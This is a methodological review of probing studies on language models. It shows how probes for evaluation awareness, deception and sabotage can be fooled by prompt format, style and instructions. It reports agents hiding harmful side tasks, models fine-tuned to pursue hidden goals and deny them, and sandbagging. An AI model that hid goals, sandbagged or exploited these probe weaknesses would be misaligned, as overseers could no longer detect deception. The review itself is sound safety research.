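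Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may also remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and length. But only αNLI has two options, so even regressing out option count would, by construction, remove the average difference between the abductive questions and the other two types taken together.

Another of their figures seems to be wrong. They report that a classifier using only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy, and take this as confirmation that option count is an easy clue. But a classifier that guessed the same type every time would also score 33.3%. One that used option count should do much better, since it could label all 250 two-option questions as abductive and all 500 four-option questions as deductive, and get $500/750$, or 66.7%, right. The classifier may have failed to use option count, or option count may not have varied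 in the data it received.

Option count can't be the whole explanation, because the probe still separated the two four-option benchmarks almost perfectly when only those two were included. These benchmarks differ in vocabulary, topic and style, as well as in the intended type of reasoning.

Two further experiments avoid the regression problem but provide only weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They call this only slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance, but with about 750 independent answers the difference would be more than five standard errors. The reasoning is therefore probably related to the intended type, though topic or wording could explain the relation. They also steered the model along the differences between the types' average activations.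 This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. The test used at most 15 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Another analysis would at least show the overlap. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting the activations from several labels at once. It then leaves out one label at a time and measures how much the prediction worsens. If leaving out grammatical category doesn't worsen the prediction but leaving out word identity does, the category adds nothing beyond the word. On Sahoo and colleagues' data, leaving out source or reasoning type alone would make no difference, because each label can replace the other, but leaving out both would worsen the prediction. The researcher would then see that the two can't be separated, instead of attributing everything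 to format on the basis of a 33.5% accuracy.

Only new data can separate the type of reasoning from the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing types of reasoning within one benchmark, or writing all three types in the same format with similar vocabulary. One could also use several benchmarks for each type and test the probe on a benchmark left out of its training. Writing deductive questions in αNLI's two-option format and abductive ones in LogiQA's would supply the missing combinations of reasoning type and format.

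## What have such checks found in probes for deception and test awareness?

Several probes that detected lies or tests with high accuracy turned out to be responding to the format of the prompt or the instructions in it. In some of the same experiments, a new probe trained on better data could read the trait from the same model, so the first probe's failure doesn't mean the model lacked a representation of the trait.

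### Test awareness and the look of a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only during tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* looked for this awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using difference-of-means probes built from contrasting pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, and they differ only in the answer, "yes" or "no". The researchers scored the probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which mixes test questions with requests from real users.

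The selected probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. The study concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of test awareness and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

The baselines are too weak for that conclusion. Noël trained a classifier on 725 word counts from the same dataset, and it separated tests from user requests with an AUROC of 0.993. The test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, so words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to a user. The word-count classifier learned from labels in this dataset and the Llama probe did not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But any direction related to format or source could score well on these data.

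The random directions were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the probe's layer from 80 candidates by its AUROC on this same dataset but tested the random directions only at that layer. If 0.517 is an average over many directions, it doesn't show how well individual directions separated the classes, because those that rank the classes backwards cancel those that rank them correctly.

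The study then applied the probe to prompts from four deception tests. The probe classified all the prompts from an insider-trading scenario as test-like, along with 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of a role-playing set and 37% of a set called AI Liar. The researchers suggest that these tests already look artificial to the model. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that maths questions from real users scored as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems. Both observations are consistent with the probe responding to format.

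*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by crossing context with format. The benchmark questions came from standard tests of knowledge, science and maths, and the ordinary prompts from real chats. For the missing combinations, the study had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational test prompts. One probe saw only benchmark questions and ordinary chats during training, with lengths matched. Another saw all four groups. At layer 24, they classified these shares of the prompts as tests:

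| Prompts | Intended class | Trained on two groups (%) | Trained on four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | Use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | Use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

Rewriting a user's request as a benchmark question was enough to make the two-group probe classify it as a test. Rewriting it in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than the formality of the language.

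A person who saw a question with four lettered options would probably take it for a test. If the model does the same, a perfect probe for the model's belief would flag the rewritten requests too. The 94.5% figure shows that the probe can't identify a prompt's source once the format changes, but not whether it detects the format itself or a belief the model formed from the format.

The four-group probe is also hard to interpret. Its success shows that the activations contain information that separates the intended classes in these data, regardless of format. But its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. It could also have used length, because the dialogue lines were shorter than the other prompts. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. Real users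 might also type such requests for harmful help, so the model may not have recognised them as tests either. Still, the result is no evidence that training on four groups produced a general detector of tests.

The study doesn't claim that the model is unaware of being tested. Its negative result concerns probes trained in the usual way.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Researchers have also used such probes to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues found a positive correlation between probe score and model size across 15 models, while Manek found a negative one across 11. Noël showed that the wording of the prompts used to build the probe can produce either result.

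Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of framings. The task text was identical in every pair. For each pair and model, Noël took the difference of means at every layer and calculated the score used in earlier work:

$$\max_\ell \,\big|\,\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\,\big|$$

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on which test framing was paired with which description of ordinary use. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Three pairs with the same test framing gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82, so changing only the description of ordinary use reversed the conclusion about whether the score rises or falls with model size.

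Correlations based on four models are unstable, so a wide range of values could have come from chance. But when Noël split the test items in half, the slope for a given pair of framings was similar in both halves, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set. The correlations also included both positive and negative values in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

The model itself accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest came from an interaction, because different framings ranked the models differently. Noël expresses the consequence as a reliability coefficient, the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between models. With $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ blocks of test items, it is

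$$R = \frac{V}{V + F/k + I/n + E/(kn)}$$

where $V$ is the variance between models, $F$ the variance from their different responses to framings, $I$ the same for test items, and $E$ the remainder. One pair of framings and one block of items gave 0.018. Even unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. A common standard is 0.80. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore spend their effort on writing more framings.

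Noël also measured how high a meaningless direction scores under the same rules. Manek's direction came from 204 questions, each with two opposite answers, and was the average difference between their activations. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{204}\sum_{i=1}^{204} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1 \text{ at random}$$

The new direction uses the same prompts and pooling, but the coin tosses remove its connection with test awareness. Directions made this way still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while these directions averaged 0.220 (an AUROC of 0.72) with one format and 0.203 with the other. They can score this well because the formula takes the best layer and ignores the sign, and because many directions in these activations are related to format.

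One of the four models beat the meaningless directions by a two-standard-deviation criterion with one prompt format, and two other models did so with the other format. Manek's released code contains both formats but no record of which one produced the published scores.

These percentages apply to Manek's scores, not to the probe on Llama-3.3-70B, whose AUROC of 0.816 corresponds to 0.316 on the same scale. That is higher than the values Noël gives for meaningless directions on Qwen models, but Noël did not run the control on the Llama model. Chaudhary and colleagues' result survived a weaker check, a correction for choosing the best layer, which lowered their correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël criticizes only the method of measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

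### Lies in an unfamiliar style

Deception probes have a similar weakness when the lies and honest answers in their training data come from different system prompts. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to be honest and once with a system prompt to give false answers. Linear probes at the last token of the reply separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

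Kumar then asked for the same kinds of answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4B model, 0.609 for the 12B model and 0.485 for the largest. Kumar argues that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the stylistic cues the probe had learned.

For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar trained new probes on the plain answers plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The 27B probe recovered almost completely, but the experiment also changed the layer:

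| Style absent from training | Plain answers only, layer 27 | Plain answers only, layer 34 | Varied styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data. But a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 at layer 34, so changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the 0.498 improvement, and adding styles accounts for the remaining 0.062. Kumar selected layer 34 while training on the varied styles, so the variety may have both improved the probe's weights and led to a better layer. Either way, the near-chance result at layer 27 didn't mean that the 27B model had stopped representing the difference between the two conditions.

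It is less clear that this difference is deception. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe detected both these failed lies and the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27B model, so it must detect something that an instruction to lie produces even when no lie follows. That could be an intention to deceive, which a monitor should catch, or just the presence of the instruction. Training on more styles doesn't separate these explanations, because the instruction still predicts the label in every style.

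A text-only baseline using word counts did not reveal the problem. Its AUROC was only about 0.48 to 0.56, so it must have excluded the system prompt, which would have made the task easy. The model's activations could still carry information from that prompt, even though the probe seemed to have found something a reader could not see.

Kumar ruled out one other nuisance, the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. Removing its linear effect lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004 in 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the 27B probe had an AUROC of only 0.147 on a dataset in which the model's answers contradicted its beliefs. The probe generally ranked honest answers as more deceptive than false ones, so what it had learned did not carry over to this kind of lie.

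### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes from earlier work on models playing characters with false beliefs. Three open models answered factual questions as themselves and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers, which the researchers checked by hand.

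In the original conversations, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the standard assistant prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also wrote three conflict tests, in which truth and a possible nuisance point in opposite directions:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples of wrong answers that earn a reward, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
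- For the character's belief, the system prompt describes someone who privately holds a false belief but may or may not express it.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer to "What is 7+6?" is "[11]", while the true one is "(13)".

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| The probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
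|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with an incentive to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
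| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored below 0.5 on compliance, so they usually rated a false statement that followed instructions as more honest than a true statement that disobeyed them. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored 0.956 on compliance, but only 0.196 on the original prompts and 0.000 on the character's belief, so it can hardly be a good lie detector.

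Like any failed conflict test, these results are evidence about the probes, not about whether Llama represents truth. The new probe is direct evidence that truth was readable. Its training data included true and false statements, and questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. The true answers to those questions were improbable and disobeyed the prompt, so only truth could predict all the labels.

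The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues built the training data to remove both nuisances. The score of 0.976 after a character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. The probe's AUROC on the character data was at least 0.900 in all three models.

The list of nuisances is probably incomplete. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so some property not on the list must have caused the low score.

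These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compare each answer with what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self, so when the model plays a flat-earther and denies that the earth is round, they count the denial as a lie. Someone who thinks a character is sincere when it expresses its own beliefs would want a probe to follow those beliefs, and would not count some of these results as failures. The researchers chose their definition for safety reasons, because a false answer can harm a user whatever led the model to give it.

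### Probes that held up

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results from a larger and more varied dataset. The dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including ordinary chats, games of deception and false reports about the output of software tools. A transcript counts as deceptive if the assistant contradicts something already established in it or, in some cases, a well-known fact.

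Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Replying "yes" is a lie if the earlier answer was false, and replying "no" is a lie if it was true. When all four combinations are equally common, neither the truth of the earlier answer nor the final word predicts the label alone, so a probe has to combine them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the dataset by label and controlled for length and number of messages. Where models had written their own lies, the researchers added text the model had not written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a clue.

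They tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In half the test runs in SHADE-Arena, the system prompt gave the agent a harmful side task to hide from the user. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured the probe's score with the answer "No." and with the answer "Yes." They used the difference:

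$$s_{\text{contrast}} = s(\text{“No.”}) - s(\text{“Yes.”})$$

Subtracting one score from the other removes any effect of the transcript's topic or style that is equal in both. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, another set of agent tasks. The strongest language models that monitored the agents' visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

The choice of negative examples addresses the problem in Kumar's data. They include all steps from honest runs and also the steps of a sabotage run before the agent first works on its side task. Those early steps follow the same system prompt as the sabotage. For the model Kimi K3, there were 9,482 honest steps and 3,915 early steps. A probe that detected only the side-task instruction would rank sabotage above every honest step but tie with the early ones, which gives an AUROC of

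$$\frac{9482 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3915}{9482 + 3915} \approx 0.85$$

Two probes that combined many tokens and six layers reached 0.98, well above the 0.85 that a probe could reach by detecting the instruction alone. The average of six linear probes at a single token reached 0.89, so the instruction alone could explain most of its success. A probe that also used how long the run had lasted could exceed 0.85 without detecting sabotage, because sabotage comes after the early steps. The control for length in the training data makes this less likely.

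In small models, the probes still depended on the wording of the question. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

Another experiment used lies that a reader can't identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could therefore be a lie from one version and the truth from another. Within each version, the researchers compared denials of the model's real goal with denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a version trained to underperform in maths.

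The denials differ in topic as well as truth, because each version was trained on its own goal and not on the others. A probe might therefore be detecting that the topic is familiar. One version can be used to test this, because it promotes a fictional cloud company only to customers the system prompt describes as enterprise users. The probe separated this version's false denials to enterprise users from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the same version denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, so familiarity with the topic can't be the full explanation.

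The probe had no clear advantage over the model's own output here. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The main results include no nuisance control probes for properties such as topic or style, and no conflict test for compliance. The text monitors worked from instructions and had no training on FIBS. A text classifier trained on the same transcripts would better measure what the activations add.

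### Which training data helped

A large dataset isn't enough to make a probe reliable. Of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, the one trained on truthful and dishonest replies in the same context had the most examples (129,776) and the lowest score on compliance. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did generally keep improving with more data, up to 152,980 training transcripts. But every training set in that experiment included all 28 sources, so it provides little evidence about the effect of variety.

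There is better evidence for matching the context of true and false answers. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the two probes trained on statements or replies in matched contexts lost less than 0.02 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The probe trained on "Did you lie?" and one trained on opposite instructions lost more than 0.4, but another trained on opposite instructions, which the table leaves out, lost only about 0.1. In the training data for all three, an instruction to be honest or deceptive revealed the label. Matching the context did not protect the two stable probes from the compliance test, though. That required training examples in which the true answer disobeyed the instruction.

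Training on a model's own lies seems less important. Kumar's probes were trained on answers each model had produced itself, and they still failed on new styles. FIBS contains almost no text from the models Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, but the probes worked on those models' own actions. These comparisons involve different models and different kinds of lies. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train two probes on the same model, one with its own lies and one with another model's, keeping the topics, prompts and amount of data the same.

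## When fine-tuning raises probe accuracy, is the change specific to the trait?

Fine-tuning can make a sycophancy probe more accurate for reasons that have little to do with sycophancy. The gain may come from a general representational change, which makes many properties of a text, including sycophancy, easier for probes to detect. Or it may come from a trait-specific change, which alters how the model represents sycophancy more than how it represents comparable properties such as length. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the trait probe's gain with the gains of control probes on nuisance features, by applying the probe trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one, and by fine-tuning another model on data without the trait.

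All of these comparisons require running both models on the same fixed texts. If each model wrote its own replies, the fine-tuned model's flattery might be more blatant, and the probe's accuracy would then rise because the text had changed.

### What fine-tuning did to BERT

Researchers first studied this question in BERT and related models. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers and did not erase the model's linguistic information. Fine-tuning also had a weaker effect on sentences unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

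In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) divided activations into non-overlapping clusters that each contained only one label. Fine-tuning the smallest BERT model on part-of-speech tagging reduced the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20, but the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. When the task was to sort questions into 50 types, the number of clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68.12% to 84.04%. Fine-tuning simplified the arrangement of the activations in both cases, but accuracy rose substantially only in the second.

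In a larger BERT model, the labels moved further apart but largely kept their relative positions. Fine-tuning on a related task also changed the distances between labels, so a label can become easier for a probe to predict even if nobody trained the model on it.

The rearrangement only partly carried over to new text. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between labels in the training set with those in the test set. For part-of-speech tags in one model, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.72 after fine-tuning. A probe fitted and tested on the fine-tuning examples could therefore overstate the change on other text, so researchers should keep those examples out of the probe data.

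The size of a gain can also depend on pooling. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They then trained linear probes to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words were swapped. In BERT's upper layers, probes on the first token gained 4.73 percentage points on average, but probes on the average of all tokens gained only 1.45.

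Probes on the fine-tuned model's first token rarely did better than probes on the original model's averaged tokens, so much of the information was already there before fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers after fine-tuning, which may have gathered existing information at the token that the probe read. A trait probe that reads the last token could gain accuracy in the same way, which is a reason to repeat the comparison with averaged activations.

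### Subtracting the nuisance gains

The basic test subtracts the average gain of the nuisance control probes from the gain of the trait probe. The researcher refits every probe on each model, with the sample sizes and difficulty matched as described earlier. If $a$ is a probe's accuracy on held-out texts, the difference of gains for a trait $T$ and $K$ nuisances is

$$D = \Big[\operatorname{logit} a_T^{\text{after}} - \operatorname{logit} a_T^{\text{before}}\Big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\operatorname{logit} a_k^{\text{after}} - \operatorname{logit} a_k^{\text{before}}\Big]$$

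where $\operatorname{logit} a = \ln\big(a/(1-a)\big)$ is the log-odds of a correct classification.

Measuring gains in log-odds instead of accuracy limits the effect of ceilings. A length probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can gain at most 0.05, so a sycophancy probe that rises from 0.70 to 0.80 would always appear to gain more. In log-odds, a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 and a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 are both about 0.53.

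Here are two invented fine-tuned versions of one model. The sycophancy probe has the same accuracy in both.

| Probe | Original model | Version A | Version B | Gain in A (log-odds) | Gain in B (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Length | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Sentence form | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

In version A, the nuisance probes gain 0.71 on average, so $D = 0.67 - 0.71 = -0.04$. Length and sentence form have become easier to read by about as much as sycophancy, so the result shows no change specific to the trait. In version B, the nuisance probes gain only 0.06, so $D$ is about 0.61. The factor by which the odds of a correct classification grew is 1.85 times as large for sycophancy as for the nuisances. The sycophancy probe's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.82 in both versions, so that rise alone cannot distinguish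 them.

The exact value in version A means little because even its sign depends on the scale. Subtracting accuracies instead of log-odds gives $0.12 - 0.105 = +0.015$.

Sampling error affects $D$ more than it affects a single accuracy, because $D$ combines six accuracies. The log-odds of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent texts have a variance of about $1/\big(n\,a(1-a)\big)$. With 400 texts per probe and independent errors, $D$ has a standard error of about 0.22 in version A and 0.21 in version B. The 95% intervals are roughly −0.46 to 0.38 and 0.2 to 1.0. Version B therefore shows a gain beyond the nuisances, while the interval for version A doesn't rule out a moderate one. Testing both models on the same texts usually narrows these intervals, because many texts are hard to classify in both models. The researcher can measure this with a bootstrap that resamples whole texts, keeping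 all the results for each text together.

### When the nuisances would not have gained equally

The subtraction assumes that, without any trait-specific change, the trait probe would have gained as much as the average nuisance probe. Economists make a similar assumption when they compare a region that changed a law with one that didn't. The assumption about probes can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same fine-tuning without its effect on the trait.

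The BERT results are a reason to doubt that the change is specific to the trait. Mosbach and colleagues probed for three properties after each of several kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for probes on the first token in BERT's upper layers.

| Property the probe detects | After training on grammar | After training on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
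| Two neighbouring words swapped | +4.73 | −4.63 |
| Two clauses swapped | +1.90 | −1.15 |
| A noun or verb replaced by another | +0.26 | −1.28 |

Suppose a trait probe had gained 3 points after the grammar training. That gain would look small next to the swapped-words probe's and large next to the replaced-word probe's, so whether it seemed specific to the trait would depend on which property the researcher had chosen as the nuisance feature. Swapped words are not a neutral comparison, because grammar training plausibly helps a model notice them.

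After training on sentiment, all three probes lost accuracy. If a trait probe's accuracy had stayed the same, $D$ would have been positive even though the trait had become no easier to read. Researchers should therefore report each probe's gain along with $D$.

Fine-tuning data can also teach the model a nuisance feature directly. If the sycophantic training replies are longer than the candid ones, fine-tuning may make both sycophancy and length easier to read, and subtracting the length gain would hide a real change in sycophancy. The opposite error, mistaking a general gain for one specific to the trait, occurs when a nuisance probe has no room to improve. Measuring gains in log-odds helps when the maximum accuracy is 1, but some probes have a lower limit. Label errors limit the parse-tree depth probe described earlier to about 0.84. If its accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.83, it would gain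 only 0.20 in log-odds despite closing most of the gap to 0.84.

Comparing the trait probe's gain with the spread of gains across many nuisance features is better than comparing it with an average of two. If the trait behaves like a random draw from the same population as 19 nuisances, its probe will have the largest gain of the 20 only one time in 20. The nuisances still need to resemble the trait. Topic, tone and formality probably resemble sycophancy more than token count does, because a model has to combine many words to recognise them.

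A positive $D$ can also come from a nuisance that isn't on the list. If fine-tuning has made the echo of the user's belief easier to read, a sycophancy probe trained on correlated replies will become more accurate while the accuracy of the probes for length and sentence form stays the same. The researcher can check for this by measuring the trait probe's nuisance sensitivity before and after fine-tuning. If sensitivity to the echo rises along with accuracy, the echo may explain the gain.

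### Frozen and refitted probes

So far, every probe has been a refitted probe, trained anew on each model. A frozen probe is one that the researcher trains on one model and applies unchanged to another. With two models and two probes there are four combinations. Write $A_{mp}$ for the AUROC on model $m$ of a probe fitted on model $p$, where 0 is the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. The refitted gain then splits into two parts:

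$$A_{11} - A_{00} = (A_{10} - A_{00}) + (A_{11} - A_{10})$$

Changes in the activations account for $A_{10} - A_{00}$, measured with the old probe. Replacing the probe accounts for the rest, $A_{11} - A_{10}$.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The classes have become easier to separate along the old direction |
| Unchanged | Rises | The classes now differ along a direction that the old probe didn't use |
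| Falls | Unchanged | The old direction no longer fits, but the trait is as readable as before |
| Falls | Falls | The trait has become harder to read with a linear probe |

Probes for length and sentence form can show the same patterns, so the researcher should freeze and refit those probes too. If all the frozen probes fail after fine-tuning, the failure of the frozen sycophancy probe is only weak evidence of a change specific to sycophancy.

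The fourth combination, $A_{01}$, is the AUROC of a probe fitted on the fine-tuned model and tested on the original model. If $A_{01}$ is well above $A_{00}$, the original activations already contained a direction that separated the classes better than the original probe's, and fine-tuning made a good direction easier to find from a limited sample.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested truth probes in all four combinations of probe and model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 30 characters, from Charles Darwin to the fictional computer HAL 9000, using 300 question-and-answer examples for each. They fitted one truth probe on the original model and another on each fine-tuned model, using the same true and false statements. They then scored 14,400 other statements with both probes on both models. The table gives average scores,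 which they used instead of AUROCs.

| Model | Probe from the original model | Probe from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned | −1.242 | −1.606 |

If a researcher scored each model only with its own probe, the average score would fall by 0.715, from −0.891 to −1.606. With the frozen probe, it falls by only 0.351, which is the part due to the change in the model. The remaining 0.364 comes from refitting, even though the old and new directions had a cosine of about 0.97 and the new probes were about 96% accurate on held-out statements. Fitting a probe also sets its constant and the size of its weights, so two probes can give different average scores even when their directions are almost the same.

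Fine-tuning lowered the average probe output by a similar amount whether the old probe was kept frozen (−0.351) or a new one was fitted (−0.289). The difference of 0.062 was statistically significant but only about a fifth of the effect of fine-tuning. Because the average includes both true and false statements, its fall doesn't mean that the model became worse at separating them.

### When the direction rotates

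Other kinds of fine-tuning changed the truth direction much more. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Their models were fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. For each model, they measured how far false statements had moved towards true ones, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true statement. The table shows this shift for statements denying historical atrocities.

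| Model | Cosine between old and new truth directions | Shift, refitted probe | Shift, frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | +0.41 | +0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | +0.16 | +0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | +0.29 | +0.48 |

The denials moved towards the truth in all three models with both the frozen and the refitted probe, so refitting can't have created the effect. The size of the effect is less certain, since the frozen probe gives a shift more than three times as large as the refitted probe does for Qwen 3 8B. This is possibly because the refitted scale resets 0 and 1 in each model, which cancels any shift that affects all statements equally, while the frozen scale keeps it.

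Neutral statements help separate a general shift from a specific one. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the refitted probe gave a shift of +0.41 for the denials and +0.11 and +0.08 for two sets of ordinary false facts, so about 0.3 is specific to the denials. On Llama, the ordinary facts moved by only 0.01, so nearly all of the +0.29 shift for the denials is specific to them. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on three harmful datasets together, the shift for historical falsehoods reached +0.51, but part of that was a shift of the whole scale, which also raised the neutral statements.

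They contrast the low cosines in these models with the 0.97 for role-play. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 for the misaligned Llama model comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the cosine for role-play was 0.82.

What exactly the researcher freezes can matter as well. In a more intensive form of character training, the model learned from a written description of the character's outlook and from descriptions of itself in character. Sturgeon and colleagues compared falsehoods that the character would have believed with falsehoods it would have rejected. Training moved the believed ones towards the truth by more, and they measured the size of this advantage in three ways on Llama:

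| Direction | Scale | Advantage of believed falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted | Refitted | +0.201 |
| Frozen | Frozen | +0.04 |
| Frozen | Refitted | +0.39 |

The frozen direction gives the smallest or the largest result, depending on which model sets the scale. AUROC avoids this problem because multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change their ranking.

### The same trials, 0.080 and 0.986

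Refitting a probe can reverse a result even when the model has not changed. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret number, 0 or 1, and told it to report the number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The game used 15 versions of the system prompt with the same model weights. For each version, Jayabahu fitted a probe for the secret number on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. Jayabahu also applied the probe from one version, without refitting it, to the other 14.

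AUROCs on the rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. That refitted probe usually ranked the two numbers backwards, so anyone who saw only its results might have concluded that the prompt had made the model hide or invert the truth.

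A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the secret number and $p$ the answer the model is supposed to give, both coded as +1 or −1. Suppose the probe's score mixes them:

$$s = \alpha\,t + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

With an ally, the right answer is the truth, so $p = t$ and $s = t$ for every value of $\alpha$. The ally conversations therefore can't determine $\alpha$. With a rival, $p = -t$ and

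$$s = (2\alpha - 1)\,t$$

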